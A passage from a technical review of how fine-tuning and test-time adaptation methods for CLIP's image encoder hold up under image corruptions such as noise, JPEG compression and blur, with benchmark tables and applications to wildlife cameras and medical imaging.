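They report that SAE-FT matches or exceeds the best existing methods on ImageNet and its associated distribution shifts. They also say that simpler penalties like L2 recover most of the robustness, so SAE-FT's main advantage may be that researchers can inspect which features changed. SAE-FT's penalty discourages the encoder from adding new cues, but not from relying more heavily on misleading ones it already uses. For example, if nearly all the reserve's herons stand in reeds, "reeds" is already an active feature of those photographs, and the encoder can strengthen it without being penalized.

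Another limit is that the penalty compares the two encoders only on the training photographs. If those are clean, no part of the loss pulls the embedding of a noisy photograph of a heron towards that of a sharp one. Even if the penalty worked perfectly and its effect carried over to images outside the training set, the fine-tuned encoder would extract the same features from a noisy photograph as zero-shot CLIP does.

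### How the methods perform on corrupted images

Aminbeidokhti and colleagues provide a direct comparison. They fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and images 32 pixels square, and tested it on the 15 standard corruptions at severity 5. The table adds their DomainNet results for contrast. (PACE is a variant of LoRA that adds noise to the adapted features and trains the model to give consistent results.)

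| Method | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100-C, severity 5 | Share retained | DomainNet, other styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 64.3% | 33.3% | 52% | 70.1% |
| Linear probe | 74.1% | 42.9% | 58% | 62.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 89.7% | 57.6% | 64% | 61.5% |
| LoRA | 89.9% | 55.0% | 61% | 69.0% |
| PACE | 87.4% | 54.7% | 63% | 71.5% |
| GMixout | 90.9% | 62.1% | 68% | 72.6% |
| Model soup of five | 91.1% | 63.0% | 69% | 65.0% |

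Zero-shot CLIP has the lowest accuracy on corrupted images and retains the smallest share of its clean accuracy, although it beats full fine-tuning by almost nine points on DomainNet. LoRA matches full fine-tuning on clean CIFAR-100 images, but it is 7.5 points more accurate on DomainNet and 2.6 points less accurate on corrupted images. PACE also beats full fine-tuning on DomainNet and does worse on corrupted images. At least on this task, staying close to the pretrained model seems to improve accuracy under natural shift and reduce it slightly under corruption.

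The soup beats full fine-tuning by 5.4 points on corrupted images but only 1.4 on clean ones. This may be because single models react to noise in partly random ways, which averaging cancels. The soup's lead over GMixout is small, and Aminbeidokhti and colleagues ran several random seeds only on other datasets, so we can't confidently rank the two.

This evidence has gaps. The scores are averages over all 15 corruptions, so they could hide differences between corruptions such as JPEG compression and noise. The images are tiny, and zero-shot CLIP struggles most with tiny images. The comparison omits WiSE-FT and FLYP. The two-stage method of Kumar and colleagues was tested, but it scored 74.6% on clean images and 43.0% on corrupted ones, almost the same as a linear probe. Its second stage apparently changed very little, so the result doesn't show how well the method performs when it works properly.

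Results on Hwang and colleagues' ImageNet-RIB benchmark seem to support the opposite choice. The next table shows the benchmark's mRI, which is the average change in accuracy on other datasets, for OpenAI's ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16.

| Method | Average change |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | −38.0 points |
| WiSE-FT | −18.1 points |
| Model soup | −16.0 points |
| LoRA | −3.6 points |
| Linear probe | −2.0 points |

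Here the methods that change the pretrained model least do best. The two results are compatible because ImageNet-RIB measures what a model loses on other datasets, only some of which contain corrupted images, while CIFAR-100-C measures what it gains on corrupted images from its own task. The reserve cares more about compressed pictures of its own birds, so the CIFAR-100-C comparison is closer to its needs, even though the images are small.

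ImageNet-RIB's harsh training settings also put averaging at a disadvantage. Picking the original or the fine-tuned model at random for each image would lose 19.0 points on average, only slightly more than the 18.1 points WiSE-FT lost. In Wortsman and colleagues' experiments, the averaged model always did at least as well as a random choice and often outperformed both the original and the fine-tuned model. A gentler optimiser setting prevented most of the loss, so choosing sensible settings helped more than repairing a collapsed model afterwards.

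A method that preserves most of the model's other abilities can be less accurate on the target task. In Aminbeidokhti and colleagues' experiments, a linear probe was 15.6 points less accurate than full fine-tuning on clean CIFAR-100 images and 6.7 points less accurate on ImageNet. Wortsman and colleagues found a gap of only 1.4 points on ImageNet with the same encoder, so the gap also depends on the training recipe. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on both tasks in Aminbeidokhti and colleagues' experiments, which makes it the better choice for a team that needs to keep the model's other abilities.

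### When the zero-shot model is weak

iWildCam is a good test of whether averaging with the zero-shot model hurts when that model is bad at the task. The dataset contains wildlife photographs from camera traps, and its shifted set comes from cameras not used in training. The scores below are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each species and weights all species equally.

| Encoder | Cameras | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 |
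|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14@336px | Familiar | 15.1 | 52.1 | 55.8 |
| ViT-L/14@336px | Unfamiliar | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | Familiar | 11.5 | 46.5 | 38.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | Unfamiliar | 12.7 | 36.4 | 31.1 |

Wortsman and colleagues' results for the larger encoder conflict with Aminbeidokhti and colleagues' results for the smaller one. (The second group labels its WiSE-FT scores "micro-F1", but this is probably a slip, because the zero-shot scores are identical to those it elsewhere calls macro-F1.) Aminbeidokhti and colleagues conclude that interpolation doesn't help when zero-shot CLIP performs poorly, but poor zero-shot performance can't be a sufficient explanation. Zero-shot CLIP performed poorly in both experiments, yet in one of them interpolation gained 6.2 points on unfamiliar cameras. Wortsman and colleagues also saw a gain on satellite images, where the zero-shot model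 was only 28% accurate.

The groups used different encoders and training recipes, and Wortsman and colleagues wrote special captions for iWildCam, any of which could matter. The ViT-B/16's weights may have changed too much during fine-tuning for the averaged weights to work well. The size of the scores may also matter, because an average favors the model with larger gaps between its class scores, so a zero-shot classifier that is often wrong by a wide margin can overrule a better one. Whatever the cause, averaging hurt LoRA most, cutting its score on unfamiliar cameras from 35.9 to 23.2.

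Zero-shot CLIP also does badly on very noisy images. The iWildCam results don't show whether interpolation would help there, but they are a reason not to assume α = 0.5. Wortsman and colleagues found that the best α depends on which model is stronger. With one training image per class, the zero-shot model outperformed the fine-tuned classifier and small values of α worked best, but the best α rose as the training data grew. If noise hurts the zero-shot model more than the fine-tuned one, the best α for noisy images should be closer to 1.

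The effect of interpolation also depends on how the zero-shot model fails under noise. If noise only narrows the gap between the top caption's score and the others, the fine-tuned model will determine most predictions and interpolation will do little harm. If noise pushes every photograph towards the same few captions, as the variance collapse described earlier could do, the interpolated model will have the same bias. None of the results above isolates the effect of interpolation under noise, so both outcomes are possible.

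Adversarial attacks are a more extreme case, but they are distinct from noise. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/32 on ImageNet and allowed an attacker to change each pixel by up to 4 steps out of 255. WiSE-FT, which interpolates between the fine-tuned and zero-shot models, got 0% of the attacked images right. Their method, GRACE, reached 22.4% by training on attacked images and keeping their embeddings close to those of the clean versions.

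The reserve can find out whether interpolation helps on its own pictures with a single fine-tuning run, by testing 21 values of α from 0 to 1 on held-out photographs, both clean and with realistic compression and grain. If the best value is about the same for all of them, interpolation is an easy way to improve the model. If α = 1 works best on the grainy pictures, mixing in the zero-shot weights doesn't help there, and the reserve would do better to average several fine-tuned models or include grainy pictures in the training data.

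## Training on corrupted images and adapting at test time

If the nature reserve adds grainy pictures to its training set, the model will very probably get better at handling grainy pictures. The reserve would also like it to get better at handling compressed and badly focused pictures, even though the training set has none. Most of the evidence on whether training on one corruption helps with others comes from supervised convolutional networks, and some of it predates CLIP.

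### Training on one kind of blur

According to Rusak and colleagues, early work by Geirhos and colleagues found that training ImageNet classifiers on a fixed set of corruptions did not make them generally robust to unseen ones, and that robustness did not transfer even from one type of noise to another.

Results for blur were more mixed. In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) fine-tuned VGG-16, a convolutional network, for three epochs on sharp and blurred ImageNet photographs. They simulated poor focus with a disk of radius 4 or 8 pixels, a moving subject with a horizontal smear 8 pixels long, and camera shake with random curved paths. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right class is among the model's five best guesses.

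| Training images | Sharp | Defocus, radius 4 | Defocus, radius 8 | Camera shake | Horizontal motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.9% | 81.5% | 61.0% | 69.0% | 83.3% |
| Sharp and defocus 4 | 91.4% | 89.8% | 66.9% | 73.2% | 81.1% |
| Sharp and defocus 8 | 91.0% | 85.4% | 87.9% | 79.6% | 80.6% |
| Defocus 8 only | 16.1% | 67.0% | 88.4% | 60.5% | 28.0% |
| Sharp and camera shake | 90.6% | 87.8% | 82.4% | 88.8% | 88.5% |

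Training on heavy defocus raised accuracy under camera shake by almost 11 points but lowered it slightly under horizontal motion. Training on camera shake helped with everything. Shake paths run in all directions, so some probably resemble the straight smear of horizontal motion, which the disk-shaped blur of defocus never does. Blur strength also matters, since training on mild defocus helped little with heavy defocus.

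The network trained only on heavy defocus, without sharp images, gained half a point on that blur but lost 75 points on sharp photographs. Vasiljevic and colleagues also tried deblurring the pictures and passing them to the original network. This worked less well than fine-tuning on a mixture, even when they knew the exact blur.

### Training on noise

Noise transferred better once researchers tuned its strength. Rusak and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it with Gaussian noise on half the images in each batch. The best standard deviation was about 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, which is higher than the 0.38 ImageNet-C uses at severity 5.

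They point out that Geirhos and colleagues had used much stronger noise. Ford and colleagues saw only a small benefit, but they had trained a different network from scratch and added noise to every image, with σ ranging from zero to a maximum.

The next table gives accuracies for several ResNet-50 models. The last column is approximate because it comes from subtracting the twelve other corruptions from the total.

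| Training | Clean | All 15 corruptions | 12 without noise | 3 noises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% | 27% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% | 59% |
| Gaussian noise, the benchmark's five σ values | 76.1% | 49.2% | 45.2% | 65% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% | 40% |
| Adversarial noise, independent pixels | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% | 65% |
| Adversarial noise, correlated neighbours | 76.1% | 50.4% | 47.0% | 64% |

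With σ = 0.5, accuracy rises by about 32 points on the three noises and by 5 on the other twelve corruptions. The benefit does transfer beyond noise, but the three noises account for more than 60% of the overall gain while making up a fifth of the benchmark. The two Gaussian recipes have almost the same overall score, but the one that copies the benchmark's σ values does better on noise and worse on everything else.

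Adversarial noise training replaces Gaussian noise with noise from a small generator network. The classifier's weights θ and the generator's weights φ have opposite goals:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\big], \qquad \delta \sim p_\phi,\; \|\delta\|_2 = \epsilon$$

The generator searches for the most damaging kind of noise of a fixed total size ε, and the classifier learns to classify images correctly despite it. Unlike an ordinary attack, the generator doesn't take the image as input, so it can't tailor the noise to particular details. The difference matters, since a ResNet-50 trained against ordinary attacks classified 29.1% of ImageNet-C images correctly, ten points less than a standard ResNet-50.

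### Speckle noise, corruption by corruption

Rusak and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on speckle noise, and it reached 46.4% on ImageNet-C. *The Many Faces of Robustness*, by Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, lists errors on each corruption for a ResNet-50 with and without speckle training. These errors are relative to AlexNet, which scores 100, and lower is better.

| Corruption | Ordinary ResNet-50 | With speckle training | Change |
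|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 80 | 51 | −29 |
| Shot noise | 82 | 47 | −35 |
| Impulse noise | 83 | 55 | −28 |
| Defocus blur | 75 | 70 | −5 |
| Frosted glass blur | 89 | 83 | −6 |
| Motion blur | 78 | 77 | −1 |
| Zoom blur | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Snow | 78 | 76 | −2 |
| Frost | 75 | 71 | −4 |
| Fog | 66 | 66 | 0 |
| Brightness | 57 | 57 | 0 |
| Contrast | 71 | 70 | −1 |
| Elastic transformation | 85 | 82 | −3 |
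| Pixelation | 77 | 72 | −5 |
| JPEG compression | 77 | 69 | −8 |

Apart from the noise corruptions, JPEG compression improves most. The share of compressed images misclassified falls from about 47% to about 42%, calculated by multiplying the AlexNet-normalized errors by AlexNet's error. Error on clean images rises by only 0.3 points, from 23.9% to 24.2%.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested the networks on photographs that were already blurry when taken. Speckle training lowered the error on these from 58.7% to 56.9%, a gain about as modest as on the artificial blurs. DeepAugment combined with AugMix, a much more varied augmentation recipe, lowered it to 51.7%.

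All of these models are supervised ResNets. CLIP's image encoder starts from different features, and its transformer versions respond differently to blur and compression, so the sizes of the gains may not carry over. The pattern across corruptions seems more likely to hold.

### Why noise might help with compression

One possible reason is that noise obscures fine detail, so a network trained on noisy images learns to depend more on coarse structure. JPEG compression and pixelation also damage fine detail more than coarse structure.

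The earlier example of coarse and fine detail illustrates how this could work. The coarse feature has a signal and spread of 2, and the fine feature has a signal and spread of 0.2. Because the features are independent, the best linear classifier weights each one by its signal divided by its variance. On clean data, the coarse weight is 0.5, the fine weight is 5, and the classifier is 92% accurate. Adding noise with a spread of 0.2 to both features during training barely changes the coarse weight but halves the fine weight to 2.5.

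| Test data | Trained on clean data | Trained on noisy data |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92% | 91% |
| Fine feature damaged (extra spread of 0.4) | 79% | 84% |
| Coarse feature damaged (extra spread of 2) | 88% | 84% |

The classifier trained on noise loses a little clean accuracy and does better on other corruptions that damage the fine feature, but it does worse when the coarse feature is damaged. Fog and brightness changes alter coarse structure, which fits their zeros in the speckle table. Rusak and colleagues mention that Ford and colleagues saw large drops on certain corruptions after Gaussian training. Zoom blur does not fit this explanation well, because it removes fine detail and accuracy on it still did not improve.

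### What a speckle score measures after speckle training

Speckle noise is one of ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions, so training on it follows the rule that test corruptions must be unseen. After that training, though, a model's accuracy on speckle noise measures how well it learned the augmentation, not how well it would handle unseen corruptions.

The problem also affects the standard noise corruptions. Speckle noise and shot noise are almost the same on bright pixels, so performance on shot noise unsurprisingly improved most.

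Rusak and colleagues put a score in brackets when the test includes a corruption the model trained on, as with the Gaussian models' scores on all 15 corruptions. The speckle model's 46.4% doesn't need brackets under this rule, but the rule looks too lenient here. Speckle training lowers the mean corruption error by 8.4 on all 15 corruptions but by only 2.9 on the twelve that aren't noise, and the smaller figure is the fairer estimate of the gain on unfamiliar corruptions. They also leave out the brackets for the model trained on correlated adversarial noise, arguing that this noise differs enough from the benchmark's noises. But that model gets about 64% on the benchmark's three noises, almost the same as the model trained on adversarial noise with independent pixels, whose score they do bracket.

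A team that trains CLIP on speckle noise can't also use speckle noise to choose the learning rate or α, because the model will score well on speckle noise with almost any choice.

### Pulling CLIP's compressed embeddings towards the clean ones

Liu and colleagues trained CLIP itself on a corruption. Their method uses no labels. It starts from the original image encoder f and trains a copy f′ on a set of images D:

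$$\min_{f'}\; -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\cos\big(f'(x),\, f'(P(x,k))\big)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\cos\big(f(x),\, f'(x)\big)$$

The first term pulls a corrupted image's embedding towards that of the clean image. The second keeps the clean embedding near its original position, so that it still matches CLIP's captions. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The second term has the same effect as the L2 penalty from the previous section, since the squared distance between vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2cos. The first term adds something that penalty lacked, because it trains the encoder to give a corrupted image nearly the same embedding as its clean version. Together, the two terms limit how far a corrupted image's embedding can be from the clean image's original embedding. If both cosines are 0.99, each angle is about 8 degrees, so the angle between those two embeddings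 is at most about 16 degrees and their cosine is at least 0.96.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-L/14 on 20,000 random ImageNet training images for 50 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.00001. They corrupted the images with JPEG compression at quality 30 to 70, using a new setting in each epoch. The table shows how λ affects zero-shot accuracy and DivergenceRadius, which measures how far compression spreads the embeddings.

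| λ | DivergenceRadius | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.084 | 68.4% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 68.3% |
| 1 (default) | 0.06 | 68.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 66.6% |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.16% |

At λ = 0, accuracy is barely above chance (0.1% for 1,000 classes), because nothing prevents the encoder from satisfying the first term by giving every image nearly the same embedding. At λ = 1, the radius shrinks by more than a quarter and clean accuracy falls by 0.4 points. The embeddings of Food101 images also become more stable, although the training images came from ImageNet.

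However, Liu and colleagues do not report accuracy on compressed images after this fine-tuning, or any results for other corruptions. The original model lost only 3.3 points to compression at these quality settings, so there was little accuracy to recover. If the loss shrank in proportion to the radius, it would fall to about 2.4 points at λ = 1, and the net gain on compressed images would be roughly half a point after subtracting the drop in clean accuracy. At λ = 0.5, the fine-tuned model would be slightly less accurate than the original. These estimates are crude because fine-tuning may change how much a given movement affects accuracy. The method might help more at the harsh settings of ImageNet-C, or with blur, which reduced the same encoder's accuracy more.

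The method is attractive for the reserve because it can use thousands of unlabelled pictures. The reserve could also add the first term to an ordinary classification loss. In either case, it should compress pictures of all species equally often, which would also stop compression from becoming a clue to the label.

### Fine-tuning on ImageNet-C itself

Training on many corruptions at once might transfer better than training on one. Hwang and colleagues tried this in ImageNet-RIB, where ImageNet-C is one of the eight fine-tuning sets.

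After fine-tuning on ImageNet-C, a supervised ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet with AugReg gained an average of 5.9 points across the other seven datasets. No other fine-tuning set helped this model as much, and two of them, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, lowered its average. Adding WiSE-FT raised the gain to 6.5 points, while LoRA produced a gain of only 1.1. Hwang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the variety of corruptions and severities in ImageNet-C. They also note that training on ImageNet-C helps with the other algorithm-made datasets, but training on those datasets doesn't help with ImageNet-C.

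Some of the gain probably has nothing to do with corruption. ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing come from the same validation photographs as ImageNet-C, so a model trained on ImageNet-C has already seen their pictures, with the labels. After fine-tuning on the clean validation photographs instead, the same model gained an average of 3.4 points on the same seven datasets, which suggests that the corruptions added about 2.5 points. Even this estimate may be too high, because ImageNet-C has 75 versions of each photograph and so allows much longer training.

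The gain was measured on a supervised model, not on CLIP. The heavy losses for CLIP described earlier are averages over all eight fine-tuning sets, so they don't show how CLIP responds to ImageNet-C in particular. ImageNet-C's size could soften the collapse, but it has no more distinct photographs per class than the clean validation set, and fine-tuning on that set did cause a collapse. A team that wants to try fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet-C should use the gentler AdamW setting.

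### Adapting to unlabelled pictures with BATCLIP

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model's weights to the corrupted images it receives, without labels or earlier training on them. BATCLIP, a method by Maharana and colleagues, does this for zero-shot CLIP one batch at a time.

It updates only the layer normalisation parameters in the two encoders. A normalisation layer subtracts the mean m from a vector of activations h, divides by the standard deviation s, then rescales and shifts the result:

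$$\gamma \odot \frac{h - m}{s} + \beta$$

BATCLIP trains γ and β, which make up about 0.044% of CLIP's weights.

Earlier methods such as TENT minimise the entropy of the predictions, which makes the model more confident. But the model's top prediction for a corrupted image is often wrong. For the compressed heron photograph from the first section, minimising entropy would push the model further towards "egret".

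BATCLIP keeps the entropy loss and adds two objectives. It first labels each image in the batch with the model's own prediction, called a pseudo-label, and averages the embeddings of the images with the same pseudo-label. For class c this average is $\bar v_c$, and the caption's embedding, scaled to length 1, is $\hat z_c$. The two objectives are

$$L_{\text{pm}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c \bar v_c \cdot \hat z_c, \qquad L_{\text{sp}} = \sum_{c}\sum_{l \ne c}\big(1 - \cos(\bar v_c, \bar v_l)\big)$$

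where C is the number of classes. Training minimises the entropy minus both of these, so it increases them. The first moves each class average towards its own caption. The second moves the class averages apart, which directly opposes the crowding of embeddings seen in corrupted images.

Maharana and colleagues tested the method with ViT-B/16 at severity 5. SAR, one of the methods they compared, also minimises entropy but filters out unreliable images.

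| Test | Zero-shot | TENT | SAR | BATCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, average | 61.2% | 62.0% | 67.4% | 73.9% |
| CIFAR-10-C, Gaussian noise | 37.9% | 15.5% | 48.0% | 61.1% |
| CIFAR-10-C, JPEG | 59.4% | 54.7% | 64.7% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-100-C, average | 35.8% | 38.0% | 41.2% | 42.1% |
| ImageNet-C, average | 24.5% | 25.2% | 29.7% | 30.7% |
| ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise | 11.2% | 5.1% | 18.0% | 19.3% |
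| ImageNet-C, JPEG | 33.3% | 36.1% | 37.5% | 38.3% |

TENT more than halves accuracy under Gaussian noise on both CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which would be consistent with it reinforcing wrong answers. On CIFAR-10-C, BATCLIP gains 23 points under Gaussian noise and 7 under compression, but on CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C it beats SAR by only about one point. With the larger ViT-L/14, its gain over zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-C shrinks from 6.2 points to 3.3.

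Nearly all of the improvement comes from separating the class averages. Training with that objective alone gives 73.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, while training only to match averages to captions gives 61.2%, no better than zero-shot CLIP. This may be partly because, with ten classes, the separation objective sums 90 terms while the matching objective averages ten, so the separation objective has far more influence on training.

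BATCLIP also improved accuracy under natural shift on Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from camera traps. The gains at the four locations ranged from 1 to 17 points.

### How much depends on the batch

Layer normalisation treats each image separately, but BATCLIP's two extra objectives need a batch with several classes. Maharana and colleagues used batches of 200 images for the CIFAR sets, which gives about 20 per class on CIFAR-10-C. For ImageNet-C they used 64, and a random batch of 64 images from 1,000 classes contains about 62 classes. Most class averages must therefore come from very few images, often just one, which may be why the gains are smaller on ImageNet-C.

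The BATCLIP paper reports that its method does as well as or better than two other CLIP methods, TPT and VTE, even with small batches. This is a low bar, since TPT averages 24.9% on ImageNet-C, hardly more than zero-shot CLIP. TPT adjusts the caption wording for each image and leaves the image encoder frozen.

The reserve's cameras would supply less convenient batches than the experiments did. Suppose a camera sends 64 noisy pictures of herons and the model labels 40 of them "heron" and 24 "egret". The separation objective then pushes two groups of herons apart and may make the error permanent. Each batch in the experiments also had a single corruption at a single severity, and the model returned to its original weights before the next corruption. A real stream mixes sharp, grainy and compressed pictures, and nothing marks when the damage changes. Taking several training steps on each batch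 does not solve the problem, because accuracy eventually declined as the model fitted the noise in that batch.

### Adapting a model that has already been fine-tuned

These results start from zero-shot CLIP, but a team with labelled images has a better starting point in a fine-tuned model. On CIFAR-100-C at severity 5, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues gained 24 points over zero-shot CLIP by ordinary fine-tuning on clean images, while BATCLIP gained 6. The two studies used different settings, but the gap is large enough to suggest fine-tuning first if labels are available.

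Adaptation could then add to the gain, because a more accurate model produces better pseudo-labels. It could also add less than it does for zero-shot CLIP, if fine-tuning has already separated the classes that noise had pushed together. After full fine-tuning as in Wortsman et al., the classifier is a matrix W and no text encoder remains to adapt, so the columns of W could replace the caption embeddings in the matching objective. Since that objective contributed so little for zero-shot CLIP, a team could also try leaving it out and adapting only the image encoder.

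## Corruption in medical images, question answering and other uses

Nearly all the results so far come from classifying photographs. Developers also use CLIP's image encoder in systems that answer questions, write captions or read medical scans. Tests of these systems support some of the ImageNet findings, but several of the main scores are weak evidence about robustness because the models performed close to chance.

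### Questions and captions

CLIP-BART joins CLIP's ResNet-101 image encoder to BART, a language model that writes the answer. *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2023) adapted it in 11 ways to four datasets. In VQAv2 and GQA, the model answers questions about photographs. In NLVR2, it judges whether a statement about a pair of photographs is true, and in MSCOCO Caption, it writes a description of an image. The study applied 19 corruptions at five severities each, plus a blank white image, for a total of 96 visual corruptions.

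Their relative robustness score is the share of clean performance that a model retains. Taori and colleagues use the same name for a change in accuracy. Performance means accuracy, except for captioning, where it means CIDEr, a measure of overlap with human-written captions. The table lists this share at severity 5, calculated from the published scores, with speckle noise first and JPEG compression second. The adapter, LoRA and prompt versions each use one trained module for all the tasks.

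| Method | VQAv2 | GQA | NLVR2 | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89.7%, 93.0% | 93.5%, 95.7% | 92.5%, 96.8% | 81.9%, 88.3% |
| Adapter | 90.7%, 94.3% | 88.1%, 88.4% | 93.2%, 96.0% | 82.4%, 86.9% |
| LoRA | 89.3%, 92.7% | 87.8%, 88.1% | 93.8%, 95.8% | 81.4%, 87.7% |
| Prompt | 94.6%, 96.3% | 96.9%, 97.4% | 97.4%, 99.0% | 81.9%, 86.3% |

Speckle noise does more harm than JPEG compression for all 11 methods on all four datasets, and Gaussian noise is usually worse still. With full fine-tuning, the caption score is 101.6 under JPEG compression, 94.2 under speckle noise and 81.4 under Gaussian noise. The segmentation results for zero-shot CLIP follow the same order.

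Prompts retain the largest share of their clean performance on the first three datasets, mainly because that performance is poor to begin with. On VQAv2, the prompt version answers 44.0% of clean questions correctly and 42.4% under compression, where full fine-tuning gets 62.1%. Chen, Gu and colleagues strike out the scores of such weak models in their main results.

The paper concludes that full fine-tuning is not the most robust method and that adapters can do better. This holds on some of the datasets if robustness means the share of performance retained, averaged over all corruptions. By actual score under speckle noise and compression, however, full fine-tuning ranks first of the 11 methods in five of the eight comparisons and is never more than about 1.5 points behind the best.

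Apart from prompts, the methods in the table differ by less than two points on every dataset except GQA. This is probably because adaptation mainly changes the language model, so each version of BART receives image features that corruption has damaged about equally. The benchmark is better evidence of how well a language model copes with damaged features than of how fine-tuning changes CLIP's encoder.

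The GQA results are odd because the shared adapter loses 5.4 points even when the images are only brightened, while full fine-tuning loses 2.4. Chen, Gu and colleagues suggest that sharing a module with the other datasets hurts robustness on GQA, and giving each task its own LoRA module does raise the proportion of performance retained under compression to 96.6%. But the shared adapter loses almost as much under brightness as under speckle noise, so part of its loss may have little to do with how badly the image is damaged.

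### Scores above 100%

Chen, Gu and colleagues describe relative robustness as running from 0 to 1, but it exceeds 1 whenever a model does better on corrupted images than on clean ones. On NLVR2, the version with separate prompts for each task scores 49.87% on clean images and 50.04% on compressed ones, a relative robustness of 1.003. Every answer is either true or false, so both scores are about what random guessing would give. With roughly 7,000 questions, chance alone moves such a score by about 0.6 points, several times the 0.17-point difference between the two.

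Zero is also a misleading baseline for these scores. When the image is blank, the adapted models keep more than half their score on the three datasets that come with text, because a model can often guess the answer from the question. If a model keeps 50% of its score without seeing anything, keeping 90% under speckle noise means losing a fifth of what the image contributed. Captioning gives the model no question to guess from, which probably explains why the caption scores fall furthest.

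Chen, Gu and colleagues also report that relative robustness, the share of clean performance a model keeps on corrupted images, fell as they increased the training data from 20% of each training set to all of it. Clean performance rose at the same time, so the models did not necessarily get worse on corrupted images. For example, if a model's score on clean images rises from 50% to 60% while its relative robustness falls from 90% to 85%, its score on corrupted images rises from 45% to 51%.

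### Medical versions of CLIP

Medical images have their own sources of corruption. Raza Imam, in MBZUAI's *When medical AI meets messy reality* (2025), gives the example of a slight head movement that blurs a retinal scan enough for a model to mistake a diseased retina for a healthy one. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2025) introduces MediMeta-C, a test set for measuring such failures. It applies seven corruptions at five severities to five kinds of medical image. The results cover Gaussian and impulse noise, motion and zoom blur, brightness, contrast and pixelation. The description also mentions JPEG compression, but the results have no column for it or for speckle noise.

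Imam and colleagues built their own model, RobustMedCLIP, from BioMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on 15 million image-text pairs from biomedical articles. They added rank-16 LoRA to the image encoder and trained it only on clean images, using up to 10% of each training set. They call this few-shot tuning, though 10% of the blood cell set is about 1,200 images. Training changes about 1% of the weights. The table compares the two models' accuracy, with accuracy on corrupted images averaged over all seven corruptions.

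| Images | Classes | BioMedCLIP, clean | BioMedCLIP, corrupted | After tuning, clean | After tuning, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 8 | 8.6% | 8.3% | 80.1% | 42.7% |
| Mammograms | 2 | 46.9% | 48.6% | 60.7% | 60.6% |
| Chest X-rays | 3 | 37.5% | 38.0% | 60.9% | 50.8% |
| Retinal photographs | 2 | 20.9% | 21.0% | 79.4% | 71.6% |
| Retinal OCT scans | 4 | 20.7% | 22.1% | 67.7% | 48.2% |

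BioMedCLIP's accuracy barely changes under corruption, but it had little room to fall, because on four of the five datasets it is below random guessing even on clean images. Imam and colleagues' conclusion that existing medical models degrade severely under corruption is therefore hard to see in these figures.

Two of the tuned results are less impressive than they look. On mammograms, another medical model, UniMedCLIP, scores exactly 39.57% on clean images and under every corruption, as it would if it always gave the same answer. Always giving the opposite answer would score 60.43%, and the tuned model scores 60.74%, which is one more correct image out of 326. On retinal photographs, always giving the same answer would score about 79.1%. Ordinary CLIP, the benchmark's baseline, scores close to that under every corruption. The tuned model therefore has a worse mean corruption error than CLIP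 (134 against 100), although neither seems to have learned the task.

On the other three datasets, fine-tuning adds 71, 23 and 47 points on clean images and 34, 13 and 26 points on corrupted ones, so the gain is about half as large on corrupted images. When CLIP was trained on all of ImageNet, it gained about as much on corrupted photographs as on clean ones. The difference may be partly because the medical training sets are far smaller.

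How much of the gain survives depends on the corruption. For example, Imam and colleagues also tested pneumonia detection on MedMNIST-C, an earlier medical benchmark:

| Chest X-rays in MedMNIST-C | BioMedCLIP | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 52.6% | 87.0% |
| Motion blur | 38.5% | 79.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 38.4% | 40.8% |
| Impulse noise | 37.7% | 37.8% |

Most of the benefit of fine-tuning CLIP on clean X-rays carried over to blurred X-rays, but almost none carried over to noisy ones. Under Gaussian noise, the tuned model is even less accurate than ordinary CLIP, which scores 47.5%. A clinic that measured accuracy only on clean X-rays would not detect this weakness.

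More training data also improved accuracy more reliably on clean images than on corrupted ones. Training on 1%, 3%, 7% and 10% of the blood cell training set gave accuracies of 46%, 66%, 73% and 80% on clean images, and 31%, 32%, 45% and 43% on corrupted ones. Imam and colleagues believe that the variety of image types matters more than the amount of data. This is plausible, but their experiment varied only the amount.

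### Where ultrasound speckle comes from

In *MedMNIST-C*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) chose corruptions separately for each type of medical image after reviewing its common faults. All 12 datasets get JPEG compression and pixelation. Microscope slides also get air bubbles and stain deposits, and skin images get the dark corners that a dermatoscope leaves. Breast ultrasound images get only one kind of noise, speckle, which Di Salvo and colleagues attribute to the scattering of ultrasound waves.

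An ultrasound probe sends a pulse into the body and records the echoes. Tissue contains many structures too small for the scanner to separate, and each returns a weak echo. The echoes from one small region add up to a wave with amplitude

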